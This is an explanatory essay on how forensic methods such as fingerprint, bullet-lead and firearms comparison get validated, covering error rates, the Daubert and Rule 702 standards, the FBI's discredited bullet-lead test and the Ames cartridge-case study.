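# Independent verification of forensic and safety evaluation methods when no opposing party tests them

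## What it takes to show that a method works, and who is expected to check

Independent verification means a check on a test by people who neither devised it nor depend on those who did. Courts, regulators and companies often rely on tests that have never had such a check. Forensic examiners judge whether two bullets came from the same gun, software produces accounts that prosecutors treat as proof of theft, an aircraft manufacturer rates the hazards of its own design, and AI developers measure how dangerous their own models are. Often the people who run such a test also designed it, and sometimes nobody with a reason to find fault has tried to. How much that matters depends on what it takes to show that a test works. This section starts with forensic science, where scientists and judges have argued over that question for decades.

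The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers whom the US president appoints, gave an example in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). An expert tells a jury that the third exon (a short stretch) of a gene called DYNC1H1 is precisely 174 nucleotides long in both the DNA from the crime scene and the defendant's DNA. The measurement is exact, and another laboratory would get the same result, but it is almost worthless as evidence that the defendant left the crime-scene sample, because more than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length. PCAST pointed out that most jurors would have no way of knowing whether the match should impress them.

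A method is repeatable if an examiner gets the same result each time from the same samples, and reproducible if different examiners do. It is accurate if it gives the right answer, both when two samples share a source and when they do not. The gene reading is repeatable and reproducible, but it is useless as a test of identity. Only validation, which means trying the method on samples for which the right answer is known, can show whether a repeatable and reproducible method is also accurate.

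PCAST's members distinguished two kinds of validity. Foundational validity is evidence from trials that a method can in principle give accurate and repeatable results, with a measured error rate. Validity as applied is evidence that the examiner carried out the method properly in the case at hand, within the conditions of the trials. A study of clean, complete fingerprints may establish the foundational validity of comparing such prints, but it gives little support for comparing a smudged partial print. A sound method can also fail in use. With DNA from a single person, the odds of a coincidental match are tiny, but laboratories do mix up samples, and PCAST's members thought that human and technical failures like these might well be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches.

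### Error rates, and why experience does not supply them

The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that the examiner wrongly calls a match, and sensitivity is the share of same-source pairs that the examiner correctly calls a match.

Suppose an examiner compares 300 pairs of marks over several years. She declares a match in 190 of the 200 pairs whose marks share a source, so her sensitivity is 95 percent. She also declares a match in 5 of the 100 pairs whose marks come from different sources, so her false positive rate is 5 percent.

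Now suppose she has only her casework to go on, and nobody tells her which pairs belong to which group. Of the five people she has wrongly tied to a crime, four plead guilty or are convicted at trial, which looks to her like confirmation. The fifth goes free when somebody else confesses. Her record now shows one known mistake in 195 matches, and she could honestly say so under oath. Without the confession, it would show none and look the same as the record of a colleague who had never made a false match. She cannot calculate her error rate because she doesn't know how many errors she made or how many chances she had to make one.

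A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. According to PCAST, the FBI's own studies with known samples point to a rate of around one in several hundred.

How much a test on known samples can show about an examiner's error rate depends on the number of samples. If an examiner makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that result is *p*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. At any higher rate, the examiner would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. This upper bound is about 3 percent for 100 tests and 26 percent for 10, so an examiner with a perfect score on ten tests might still be wrong about one time in four. PCAST's members wanted juries to hear the upper bound.

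They also warned of a less obvious way to make an error rate look low, which is to count inconclusive answers in the total. If 1,000 comparisons yielded 990 answers of "inconclusive", 10 false matches and no correct answers, the error rate across all comparisons would be 1 percent. It would be 100 percent across the comparisons in which the examiner committed to an answer, which is the kind of answer a jury usually hears.

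When a method consists of fixed, measurable steps, scientists can check each step. Many forensic methods depend instead on an examiner's judgment, and PCAST's members considered black-box studies essential for those. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many samples whose source the researchers know, and the researchers score the answers without asking about the reasoning. The FBI did this for fingerprints with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. The council said that the samples should resemble real evidence, the examiners should have no hint of the right answer, the researchers should fix the analysis in advance and open their data to others, and more than one group should reach similar results. It also said that the people who conduct or oversee the study should have no stake in the result. This last condition is the hardest to meet because the people with the most interest in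 studying a method are usually the people who use it.

### How a court is meant to expose a bad method

In an adversarial criminal trial, much of the checking of a forensic method falls to the defence. The prosecution typically calls the forensic expert, and before trial it discloses what the expert will say and, ideally, the laboratory notes behind it. The defence can then ask the judge to exclude the testimony. According to *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Academies report commissioned by Congress, some judges hold a formal hearing on this, some hear argument and rule, and some decide on the written briefs alone. The judge may exclude the evidence, limit what the expert may say, or admit all of it. If the expert testifies, the defence lawyer can cross-examine in front of the jury and call a second expert to contradict the first.

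Challenging a method in court can work. When DNA typing was new, one hearing in New York ran for twelve weeks with ten expert witnesses, and the judge excluded the evidence of a match because the laboratory had departed from accepted techniques. But DNA typing had come from mainstream biology, so many scientists outside law enforcement understood it and could explain what had gone wrong. Many other forensic techniques developed within the forensic community, and a defence lawyer may struggle to find an outside expert to testify about them.

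Each stage also depends on a lawyer who notices the problem and can pay for an expert, and the committee behind the 2009 report doubted that most criminal defendants have one. If the defence doesn't challenge a method, jurors are unlikely to question it themselves. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, put three false statements to 322 Americans eligible for jury service, including that decades of tests provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods. Sixty-four percent of respondents thought all three were true.

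Some judges have gone further and treated the trials themselves as the test. They reasoned that fingerprint comparison had met the testing requirement because opposing lawyers had been attacking it for a hundred years. A legal treatise that the National Academies committee quoted rightly calls this silly. Nobody at a trial has a known correct answer to compare with the examiner's conclusion, so even if a lawyer fails to shake her testimony, cross-examination doesn't measure her false positive rate.

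### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

Admissibility is the judge's decision on whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence. For much of the twentieth century, the leading admissibility test for new scientific techniques came from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that rejected an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a technique had to have "general acceptance" in its field. That test is easy to pass if the field means only the people who practise the technique. PCAST favoured a wider reading, and noted that the *Frye* court had itself looked to physiologists and psychologists rather than lie detector experts.

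Federal Rule of Evidence 702 dates from 1975, and in its first version it asked little more than whether a qualified expert would help the jury. In 1993 the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a civil suit over a drug and birth defects. The justices held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye* in federal courts, and that a trial judge must make sure scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. They suggested five things to consider:

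- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards exist to control how practitioners use it
- how far the relevant scientists accept it

None of the five *Daubert* factors is mandatory. The Supreme Court called the inquiry flexible, then extended it to all expert testimony (*Kumho Tire*, 1999) and told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge's ruling (*Joiner*, 1997). So a judge may admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured, and an appeals court will seldom overturn that decision. *Daubert* also binds only federal courts, while state courts try most violent crimes. By 2016, more than half of the states had similar rules, and others kept *Frye* or a variation of it.

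An amendment in 2000 wrote reliability into the text of Rule 702. The testimony had to rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, and the witness had to have applied those methods reliably to the case. PCAST's members later framed foundational validity and validity as applied to match the last two requirements. Many judges still left it to the jury to weigh the expert's basis and the application of the method, which led to a further amendment, in force since 1 December 2023. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) now requires whoever offers the expert to show the court that the testimony "more likely than not" meets every condition, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method. In a note to the amendment, the drafting committee urged judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible, and forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute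 certainty if their method is subjective.

Part of the push came from the scientists. Capra (2024), who was the drafting committee's reporter, recalls that PCAST's co-chair Eric Lander asked him for an official note on forensic testimony and wondered whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule to justify one. Capra told him that notes may only explain real changes to the text. But the PCAST report convinced Capra that the problem was genuine.

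Under the amendment, a judge does not have to find the testimony reliable if nobody objects to it, a gap the drafters left on purpose. At least one federal appeals court had earlier read *Daubert* as calling for a preliminary assessment of reliability even without an objection, so some judges may still make one. But a defendant cannot count on that, and the tighter standard helps a party most when that party knows enough to invoke it.

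### What the 2009 and 2016 reports asked for

All of this assumes that somebody has done the validation studies. A National Academies committee looked for them and found very little for many methods. Nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method it found had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. The committee did not expect judges to fix this problem. A trial judge works alone, often with little scientific training or time, and sees one case at a time, while a flaw in a method affects every case that uses it.

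The committee therefore directed its 13 recommendations at the field and at Congress. Two of them, reprinted in the National Academies' *Support for Forensic Science Research*, directly concern verification. One was for peer-reviewed research to measure the accuracy of forensic methods and the uncertainty of their conclusions. The other was for money to remove public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of law enforcement, so that examiners would no longer answer to the agencies that wanted their results.

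Seven years later PCAST set out what the missing studies should look like and assessed individual methods against that standard. Bitemark comparison did worst, with false positive rates typically above ten percent in the few studies that existed. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), PCAST was in practice calling for more research, at a cost of millions of dollars, and for federal prosecutors to stop offering, and federal judges to stop admitting, methods that lacked foundational validity.

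Prosecutors, the FBI and the laboratories' associations objected, and Koehler has collected their replies. A common complaint was that the council had ignored published studies. PCAST (2017) issued an addendum in response, but that dispute can only be settled by examining each study. The National District Attorneys Association argued that comparing marks is partly "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, so the standards for science should not apply to it. This argument seems weak in law because *Kumho Tire* had extended the judge's duty to technical and specialised testimony, although the notes to Rule 702 allow that experience alone can sometimes qualify an expert. It seems even weaker when applied to the examiner with 195 matches, who has plenty of experience but does not know her error rate.

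The American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors made a better point when it said it wanted practitioners to help design the studies. Outsiders who have never handled casework may well choose samples that are too easy, or hard in the wrong way. PCAST's condition concerns who conducts or oversees a study, so examiners can still advise on the samples without scoring the results. The research itself has come slowly. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology named four "grand challenges" for forensic science in September 2024, accuracy and reliability still came first on the list, according to CSAFE's *NIST Report Highlights Key Challenges in Forensic Science* (2024).

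### Opponents, scientific bodies and paid auditors

A defendant's lawyer and a scientific committee both check methods, but in very different ways. An opponent such as the lawyer gains if the method turns out to be wrong, and will pursue a small anomaly that a disinterested reader would let pass. This is adversarial challenge in the strict sense, and its scope is narrow. The opponent wants to win one case, sees only what the other side discloses or the judge orders it to disclose, and has no reason to continue once the case ends in an acquittal, a settlement or a guilty plea.

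A scientific body such as PCAST or a National Academies committee has no stake in winning a case. It can review a method as a whole and report that the studies needed to validate it do not exist, which no single verdict can establish. But it generally relies on published work by others and cannot stop anyone from using the method. Its reviews also tend to come late. Forensic examiners had been testifying for generations before the National Academies' 2009 report.

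Outside the courtroom, the usual checker is an auditor paid by the company being assessed. Auditors can start work before anyone has been harmed, and they often see internal material that an opposing party would have to fight to obtain. But the client picks the auditor, agrees the scope and may decide what to publish, and an auditor who finds too much can lose the next contract. A check can still be sound when the assessed company pays for it. In the clinical trials that PCAST's members used as a comparison, the drug company pays, but researchers independent of the company run the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration requires them to specify the criteria for analysis in advance, so the company cannot change the test once the results are in.

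## Bullet-lead matching at the FBI

For more than thirty years the FBI used comparative bullet-lead analysis, which links bullets by the chemistry of their lead, though hardly anyone outside the bureau had checked the method. Investigators first tried it after the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. According to *Comparative Bullet Lead Analysis* (Giannelli, 2010), the FBI used it when examiners could not compare the marks a gun leaves on its bullets, because the gun was missing or the bullet was too mangled. In 2004 the FBI counted about 2,500 cases using the method since the early 1980s and said that fewer than one in five had led to testimony in court.

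### From seven elements to one box

The examiner cuts three small pieces from the crime-scene bullet and three from a bullet found with the suspect. She dissolves each piece and sprays the solution into a plasma, a gas so hot that every element in it gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness at those wavelengths shows how much of each element the lead contains. The FBI measured seven elements: arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium.

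For each element, the examiner averages the three pieces and works out their standard deviation, a measure of how far the readings scatter around the average. The usual rule for a match, as the National Academies' *Statistical Analysis of Bullet Lead Data* sets it out, is that the two averages differ by less than twice the sum of the two standard deviations:

|average(crime) − average(suspect)| < 2 × (SD(crime) + SD(suspect))

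The FBI called two bullets "analytically indistinguishable" if, for each of seven elements, the ranges within two standard deviations of their means overlapped. *Compositional Analysis of Bullet Lead as Forensic Evidence* (Finkelstein and Levin, 2005) describes a sample in which antimony made up 1.13 percent of the lead, with a standard deviation of 0.06 of a percentage point. Two bullets with that much scatter could differ by almost 0.24 of a point and still match on antimony.

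The FBI's window was four standard deviations wide, slightly narrower than an ordinary significance test on three readings per bullet would allow. The window had to be wide because three readings give a poor estimate of the scatter. Finkelstein and Levin calculated that the FBI could have cut the window to about 2.2 standard deviations by estimating the scatter from its large stock of past measurements. Fewer bullets from different batches of lead would then have passed as matches.

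The FBI also described a procedure called chaining, in which examiners first sort a reference collection of bullets into groups. If bullet A matches B, and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C don't match. Two bullets then count as a match if both fit the same group. The statisticians who reviewed the method could build long chains of bullets with little in common from the FBI's data.

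The examiner has only compared two sets of measurements, but in court the FBI's experts also told juries where the bullets had come from. Giannelli (2018), in *Forensic Science*, collected their statements from published cases. Some experts said only that two bullets were analytically indistinguishable, or could have come from the same source of lead. Others said that the bullets had probably come from the same box of ammunition. In one federal case, the expert testified that they must have come from the same box or from another box made by the same company on the same day. An Alaska court heard that the manufacturer had made the bullets on the same day and at the same hour.

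The way bullets are made does not support such claims. Most American bullet lead comes from old car batteries, which smelters melt down in pots that can hold 200,000 pounds. The smelters cast the lead into blocks, which the ammunition maker squeezes into wire and cuts into slugs. Slugs and bullets from different wires then mix in storage bins, sometimes at several stages. The National Research Council's 2004 review of the method noted that FBI researchers had themselves found as many as 14 distinct compositions in a single box. A uniform batch of lead could also be anything from a 70-pound block to a full pot, enough for 12,000 to 35 million .22-calibre bullets.

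In the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), the review committee called the FBI's instrument the best available for the job. In the chapter on the chemistry, *Compositional Analysis*, the committee noted that examiners had not always exactly followed the procedure for dissolving samples, and that the written protocol was too sketchy for another laboratory to evaluate fully. But the main dispute was over what a match meant.

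### What a match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. To update a belief, a juror multiplies the odds she held before hearing the evidence by the likelihood ratio.

To illustrate, Finkelstein and Levin assume that two bullets from the same melt, meaning the same pot of molten lead, match 95 percent of the time and that bullets from different melts match one time in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for a match is then 0.95 ÷ 0.001 = 950. A juror who had put the odds of a shared melt at 1 to 100 should now put them at 9.5 to 1, but a juror who had started at 1 to 10,000 should still think a shared melt unlikely, at roughly 1 to 10. The starting odds depend on the other evidence in the case, and a chemist knows no more about that evidence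 than the jury does. So even if the 950 is right, the chemist has no scientific basis for testifying that the bullets "probably" came from the same melt.

What the jury wants to know is whether the crime-scene bullet came from the defendant. Call *q* the chance that an innocent person would own a bullet from the same melt as the crime-scene bullet. If the defendant did fire it, he very likely has others from that melt, so the likelihood ratio is about

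0.95 ÷ (0.95*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*))

Unless *q* is tiny, this is close to 1/*q*. The value of *q* depends on how many bullets the melt produced and where they were sold. To show how much this matters, the example below gives every owner of .22 ammunition one box of 50, filled from a single melt. The numbers of owners are invented, but the batch sizes are the two ends of the committee's range.

| Size of the melt | Who bought the boxes | *q* | Likelihood ratio |
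|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 bullets (240 boxes) | some of a million owners | 0.024% | about 770 |
| 35 million bullets (700,000 boxes) | some of a million owners | 70% | about 1.4 |
| 12,000 bullets (240 boxes) | some of 300 owners in one town | 80% | about 1.25 |

The laboratory result is the same in all three rows, but it is strong evidence in the first and almost no evidence in the other two. The chemist can't tell which row describes her case. Manufacturers did not give the committee details of where they ship their ammunition, so the committee concluded that no expert should testify to the probability that a bullet came from the defendant.

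William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist who became the method's best-known critic, tried to fill the gap by surveying shops. Science News' *Forensics on Trial* describes his survey of Juneau, Alaska, where three stores sold ammunition. He and his colleagues recorded the packing code on every box and calculated that an innocent buyer of a given brand would get the same code as a suspect 87 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the brand. A packing code shows when a box was packed, and the lead inside may come from several melts, so the survey does not measure *q* directly. It is stronger evidence against the testimony about boxes made on the same day, which in Juneau would have applied to nearly everyone who had bought the same brand as the suspect.

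### The FBI's own study of false matches

The figure of 950 was based on an assumed false positive rate of one in 1,000. When critics argued that the real rate was much higher, the FBI tried to measure it from its archive of about 23,000 bullets, collected from some 1,000 cases over 14 years. Its scientists wanted bullets from different melts, so that any match would be a false one. From each case they took one bullet for each combination of calibre or type, alloy class and, where known, manufacturer. That left 1,837 bullets, or 1,686,366 possible pairs, of which 693 matched, about 1 in 2,433. Among the 854 bullets with measurements for all seven elements, 47 of 364,231 pairs matched, about 1 in 7,750.

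The committee set the result aside because the 1,837 bullets were not a random sample. The FBI had picked them to be different, so they probably varied more than bullets in general and would match by coincidence less often. In December 2003, a federal judge in Illinois had already rejected the study on similar grounds in *United States v. Mikos* and barred an FBI expert from testifying that bullets probably came from the same melt. According to Giannelli, no federal district court had previously excluded such evidence under *Daubert*.

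Finkelstein, who had sat on the committee, and Levin thought that both the judge and the committee had reached their conclusions too quickly. They pointed out that the FBI had drawn on most of the cases in its archive, and that choosing one item from each cluster is a standard way to sample. Some of the 693 matches might also have been true ones, since two bullets from different cases could have come from the same melt.

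They also estimated what would happen if the FBI put the omitted bullets back. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with two groups of ten similar bullets, and that in the worst case all ten bullets in a group match one another. A bullet drawn at random then has nine certain matches among about 20,000 bullets. This adds 9/20,000 to the original rate of roughly 1/2,400, giving about 1 in 1,154. Because that total includes true matches as well as false ones, the rate of false matches should be lower.

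The calculation deals well with the complaint about omitted bullets, but a harder problem remains. The archive spanned many calibres, several manufacturers and 14 years, so a large share of the 1.7 million pairs presumably joined bullets nobody would expect to match. A trial is more likely to involve two bullets of the same calibre, sold in the same area at about the same time, and those could well match by chance more often. Finkelstein and Levin accepted part of this, noting that the silver content of bullets had fallen over the period and that nobody had studied how that affected the result. They also warned that the risk of a false match grows when examiners compare a crime-scene bullet with every bullet the suspect owns. At the FBI's rate, the chance of a false match with a box containing 14 compositions would be up to 14 in 2,433, or about 1 in 174.

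Other estimates were far less favourable to the FBI but no more trustworthy. The committee's statisticians ran simulations that gave false positive rates of 12.7 to 40.4 percent. The simulations assumed that the two bullets differed by only 3 to 10 percent in each element, whereas for five of the elements the typical difference in the FBI's sample was 20 to 52 percent. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, used FBI funding and data to build a model that gave a rate as high as 27 percent. She called the figure uninformative because nobody knew how much bullets vary in general or how manufacturers distribute them.

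By 2004, serious estimates of the false-match rate ranged from 1 in 7,750 to more than 1 in 4. The FBI had already been presenting matches to juries for decades, and some of its experts had testified that the rate was zero.

### Thirty years without an opponent

When Texas tried James Earhart for capital murder in 1988, nobody was equipped to contradict the FBI's expert, John Riley. Riley told the jury that from his 21 years of experience he could determine whether bullets came from the same box. He also put the likelihood that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at 0.000025 percent, "give or take a zero", which is one in four million, or perhaps one in 400,000 or one in 40 million.

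Riley conceded that he had ignored the different types of .22 bullet, and that a batch might contain several hundred thousand bullets. Those concessions should have discredited his figure. The ammunition industry later estimated that American factories make about two billion rimfire cartridges a year, a class that includes the .22. Even a batch of 200,000 would be one in 10,000 of those cartridges, 400 times Riley's figure. A correct number would still have applied to two bullets picked at random from the whole country, rather than two bought in the same part of Texas.

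A federal appeals court later acknowledged that the bullet evidence had played a significant role, and assumed that Earhart could have shown he was entitled to a defence expert under Texas law. Texas executed him in August 1999. *Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis, Minute Numbers with Infinitesimal Meaning* (Halkides, 2020) cites two scholars of the case. Wendy Koen concluded that Riley's estimate had no basis in reality, and Tucker Carrington thinks nobody will ever know for certain whether Earhart was guilty.

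Defence lawyers had almost no means of challenging this evidence. Laboratories in several other countries used the technique, but the FBI laboratory appears to have been the only one in the United States that used it regularly, so no other American laboratory had examiners who could testify for the defence. The bureau did not share its database, and it tightly controlled copies of its protocol, saying this ensured that examiners used the latest version. It said that about 50 peer-reviewed articles supported the technique, but the committee found very few on the two questions that mattered, whether a melt is uniform and how often different melts match.

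*Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis* (Gallagher, 2005) describes a 1997 New Jersey case in which prosecutors handed over the FBI expert's report 11 days before Michael Behn's trial for the murder of a coin dealer. Behn's lawyer had never heard of the technique and asked for more time to find an expert, but the judge refused. The defence had witnesses to answer the rest of the forensic evidence, but no one to answer Charles Peters of the FBI, who testified that bullets from Behn's home and fragments from the victim's body came from the same box or from boxes made on the same day. The jury convicted Behn, and he was sentenced to life in prison.

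The FBI treated the lack of successful challenges as a point in its favour. It told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that its methods had been "routinely subjected to vigorous defense scrutiny in the courts". Some judges had defended fingerprint comparison in the same way. The argument is weak in both cases because cross-examination cannot measure an error rate.

Defendants whose lawyers missed the problem at trial could also find it harder to raise later. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a lawyer was not ineffective for failing to challenge the FBI's method on grounds that scientists had not yet put forward. A New Jersey judge, however, denied Behn's first petition on the ground that his lawyer could have found an expert.

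### The smelters' records

Behn's sister Jacqueline, who taught criminology at a community college, kept looking for an expert after the trial. She searched libraries, filed freedom of information requests and eventually reached Frederic Whitehurst, a former FBI laboratory employee who had exposed sloppy work there. Whitehurst sent her to Tobin.

Tobin had been the FBI's chief metallurgist but had never done bullet-lead tests. The examiners who did them were chemists, and he doubted their assumptions that each batch of lead is uniform and that no two batches are alike. When he began reading trial transcripts, he was stunned to learn that FBI witnesses were matching bullets to boxes. He formed a team with Erik Randich, a metallurgist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and two scientists from companies that refine recycled lead.

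Tobin, Randich and their colleagues tested the FBI's assumptions without access to its database. They used the records of two smelters that supplied ammunition makers as well as battery makers. Smelters record the composition of each pot because battery makers, who buy most of their lead, have strict specifications. Castings from the same pot sometimes differed, and lead from different pots sometimes matched. The team published its findings in 2002 and concluded that a match could show, at most, that two bullets *could* have come from the same source. Others could have done the same test years earlier by asking smelters for their records.

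Of their two findings, the matches between different pots matter more, because they produce the false positives, and the committee agreed that they occur. The committee did not resolve the disagreement over their other finding, that composition varies within a pot. FBI scientists examined several of the same data sets and saw no significant variation. This disagreement hardly mattered, because if only part of a pot is uniform, fewer bullets share that part's composition and a match is stronger evidence.

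### The 2004 report and the end of the test

The FBI responded to its critics by seeking outside review. In 2000 it had hired the Ames Laboratory, where Carriquiry worked on her model, and in 2002 it commissioned the National Research Council to examine the whole method. The bureau had no say in choosing the committee's 13 members. The committee also invited the critics, but the leading ones declined to appear, and only one lawyer came to argue against the FBI.

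In its February 2004 report, the committee let the FBI keep its instrument and the seven elements it measured, but recommended replacing the statistical tests, testing examiners' proficiency regularly and publishing the protocol. Its most far-reaching recommendations limited expert testimony. Experts could say that a match made it more likely that two bullets came from the same uniform volume of lead, but should add that different volumes sometimes match by coincidence. The committee called any mention of boxes of ammunition "seriously misleading". In the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's Crime Scene Bullet Analysis Test Flawed*, which covered a draft of the findings, the forensic scientist John Thornton said the test would have very little utility if the FBI embraced them.

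The committee had reached these conclusions without analysing the FBI's full database. According to Giannelli, who was also a member, the committee asked repeatedly for the database, which the FBI described as a complete file of more than 71,000 measurements. At the last meeting, the FBI handed over a disc containing 64,869 measurements, too late for anyone to analyse it for the report.

Two statisticians from the committee, Clifford Spiegelman and Karen Kafadar, studied the disc afterwards. They found that it left out results from a technique the FBI had used before 1997, although those would have served equally well for comparison. Gaps in the numbering of bullets suggested to them that some measurements had been deleted, and many measurement errors were larger than the 2 to 5 percent the FBI claimed. This does not prove that the bureau hid unfavourable results, but it meant that even a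 committee the FBI had commissioned could not check the data behind the bureau's claims while it was writing its report.

The FBI suspended the test after the report and ended it on 1 September 2005. It said publicly that it still firmly supported the science, and gave as its reasons the cost of the equipment and the test's "relative probative value". A month earlier, Dwight Adams, the laboratory's director, had given a different reason in a private memo to the FBI's director: "We cannot afford to be misleading to a jury." The bureau still supplied affidavits to prosecutors defending old convictions. One affidavit gave 1.3 million as the maximum number of .22 bullets a batch could yield, although the committee's figure was 35 million.

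Only the FBI knew every case in which its experts had testified. It wrote to about 300 law enforcement agencies and left them to decide whether to reopen any cases. Two years later, the FBI had still taken no steps to alert the affected defendants or the courts, and time to appeal was running out, Solomon (2007) reported in *FBI's Forensic Test Full of Holes*. His investigation for the Washington Post, with the television programme 60 Minutes, found at least 250 cases in which prosecutors had introduced bullet-lead evidence. More than a dozen of those convictions had by then been overturned or were being challenged, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Criminal Convictions in Question After FBI Bullet Evidence Discredited*. The FBI then agreed to a national review.

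Michael Behn won a new trial in March 2005, when a New Jersey appeals court held that Peters's testimony rested on "erroneous scientific foundations". Prosecutors said they would not use the bullet-lead evidence again. Peters had given similar testimony against another New Jersey man, Judel Noel, whose prosecutor compared batches of lead to snowflakes and fingerprints. Noel had challenged that evidence before Tobin and Randich published their work. An appeals court sided with him, but in 1999 the state's Supreme Court reinstated his conviction.

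## Firearms comparison: tests designed by the profession itself

In published studies, hundreds of firearms examiners have judged bullets and cartridge cases whose source the researchers knew. The FBI's bullet-lead chemists had no such studies. The firearms examiners made few outright mistakes. Critics mostly accept these error counts, but they object to how the researchers chose the samples and examiners and how they scored "inconclusive" answers, three choices that the profession helped to shape.

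When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the base of the cartridge case, the explosion drives the case back against the breech, and the spiral grooves in the barrel (the rifling) scrape the bullet. Small irregularities in these parts leave marks on the softer metal of the case and bullet. An examiner fires test shots from the suspect's gun and views the bullets and cases beside those from the crime scene under a comparison microscope. She starts with class characteristics, which all guns of a model share, such as the calibre and the number, width and twist of the grooves. If those differ, she can rule the gun out. If they agree, she compares individual characteristics, the fine marks that examiners believe are unique to one gun.

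The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's own body, lets an examiner answer identification, elimination, one of three grades of inconclusive, or "unsuitable". An identification requires "sufficient agreement", which means more agreement than marks from different tools can show, and about as much as examiners have seen in marks from the same tool. AFTE sets no minimum number of matching lines, so the examiner has to judge for herself, from training and past cases, how alike the marks of two different guns can be. *Judging Firearms Evidence*, a review of more than 300 American rulings, quotes a federal judge who called the standard "circular and subjective".

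A judgement made without a numerical threshold can still be accurate, and radiologists read mammograms in much the same way. But the evidence that firearms examiners are accurate has to come from black-box studies, and an examiner can become more cautious during a study without breaking any rule.

### The first Ames study

Some early trials used a closed set. For example, an examiner might receive fifteen questioned bullets, each fired by one of ten guns, along with test shots from all ten. She only has to find the best fit for each bullet, and each one she places with confidence makes the rest easier. She doesn't have to decide whether the best fit is good enough, as she would in casework, where the gun that fired the bullet may not have been recovered. In an open-set trial, the true source may also be missing.

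In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014), Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues set out to run a proper open-set trial. They worked at the Ames Laboratory, which had earlier studied bullet lead for the FBI. In their view, no previous study had used truly independent samples, and in some an examiner had made the trial easier by removing poorly marked samples beforehand.

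The team collected cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols of one model, all firing the same type of ammunition, so class characteristics could not distinguish one gun from another. Each examiner received 15 sets, each containing three cases from one gun and a fourth, questioned case, and had to say whether the same gun had fired all four. The questioned case came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in the other ten. The examiners did not know these proportions. In total, 218 examiners returned answers.

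The Department of Defense paid for the study, and the people who scored the answers did not know who had given them. But practitioners influenced the design. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners and the crime laboratory directors' society circulated the invitations, the chair of a firearms working group advised on design and ammunition, and the FBI's firearms unit commented. Examiners worried about comparing shots fired far apart in a gun's life, so the team took each set from a span of no more than 100 shots, although published research suggested that a span of thousands would make no difference. Some examiners said they would not take part unless the answer sheet offered every grade of inconclusive.

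PCAST nevertheless judged this the only appropriately designed firearms study it could find in 2016. Advice from practitioners is not a flaw in itself, and it probably made the samples more realistic in some ways. The advice matters most for the scoring, because the team adopted AFTE's rule that inconclusive is an acceptable answer.

### One set of answers, three error rates

The examiners returned 2,178 answers on sets where the questioned case came from a different gun. They gave 22 identifications, all of them wrong, along with 1,421 eliminations and 735 inconclusives. The error rate depends on what happens to the 735:

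| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 ÷ (22 + 1,421) | 1.5% |
| Errors | (22 + 735) ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 1.0 percent. In the passages that Kaye reproduces, PCAST preferred 1.5 percent, or 1 in 66, with an upper limit of 1 in 46.

The 35 percent overstates how often examiners went wrong. Forty-five examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten different-source sets, giving 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Some laboratories forbid an elimination when the class characteristics agree, so an examiner who follows such a rule can't give an answer more favourable to the suspect than "inconclusive" in those cases.

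But the 1 percent figure is too favorable if it leads anyone to think that inconclusives are neutral. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1 percent) when the questioned cartridge case came from the same gun, and in 34 percent when it came from a different gun. An inconclusive was therefore about 33 times as likely in this study when the guns differed. Jurors who take it to mean "no information" would be ignoring evidence that helps the defendant.

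How examiners would treat those 735 inconclusive sets in real casework matters more to a defendant. In the study, they correctly identified 1,075 of the 1,090 same-source sets, so the likelihood ratio for an identification was 0.986 ÷ 0.0101, or about 98. If the pressure of a murder investigation led them to call just one in ten of the inconclusive sets a match, the false positive rate would rise to 4.4 percent and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 22. The study can't rule this out, because all the participants knew it was a test.

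The 1 percent figure is an average across examiners whose error rates differed widely. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each had ten different-source sets, so those five were wrong on about 40 percent of them, while almost all the other examiners made no false identifications. Jurors can't tell which kind of examiner is testifying unless her laboratory has tested her and disclosed the results. The Ames team concluded that laboratories need checks good enough to find error-prone examiners.

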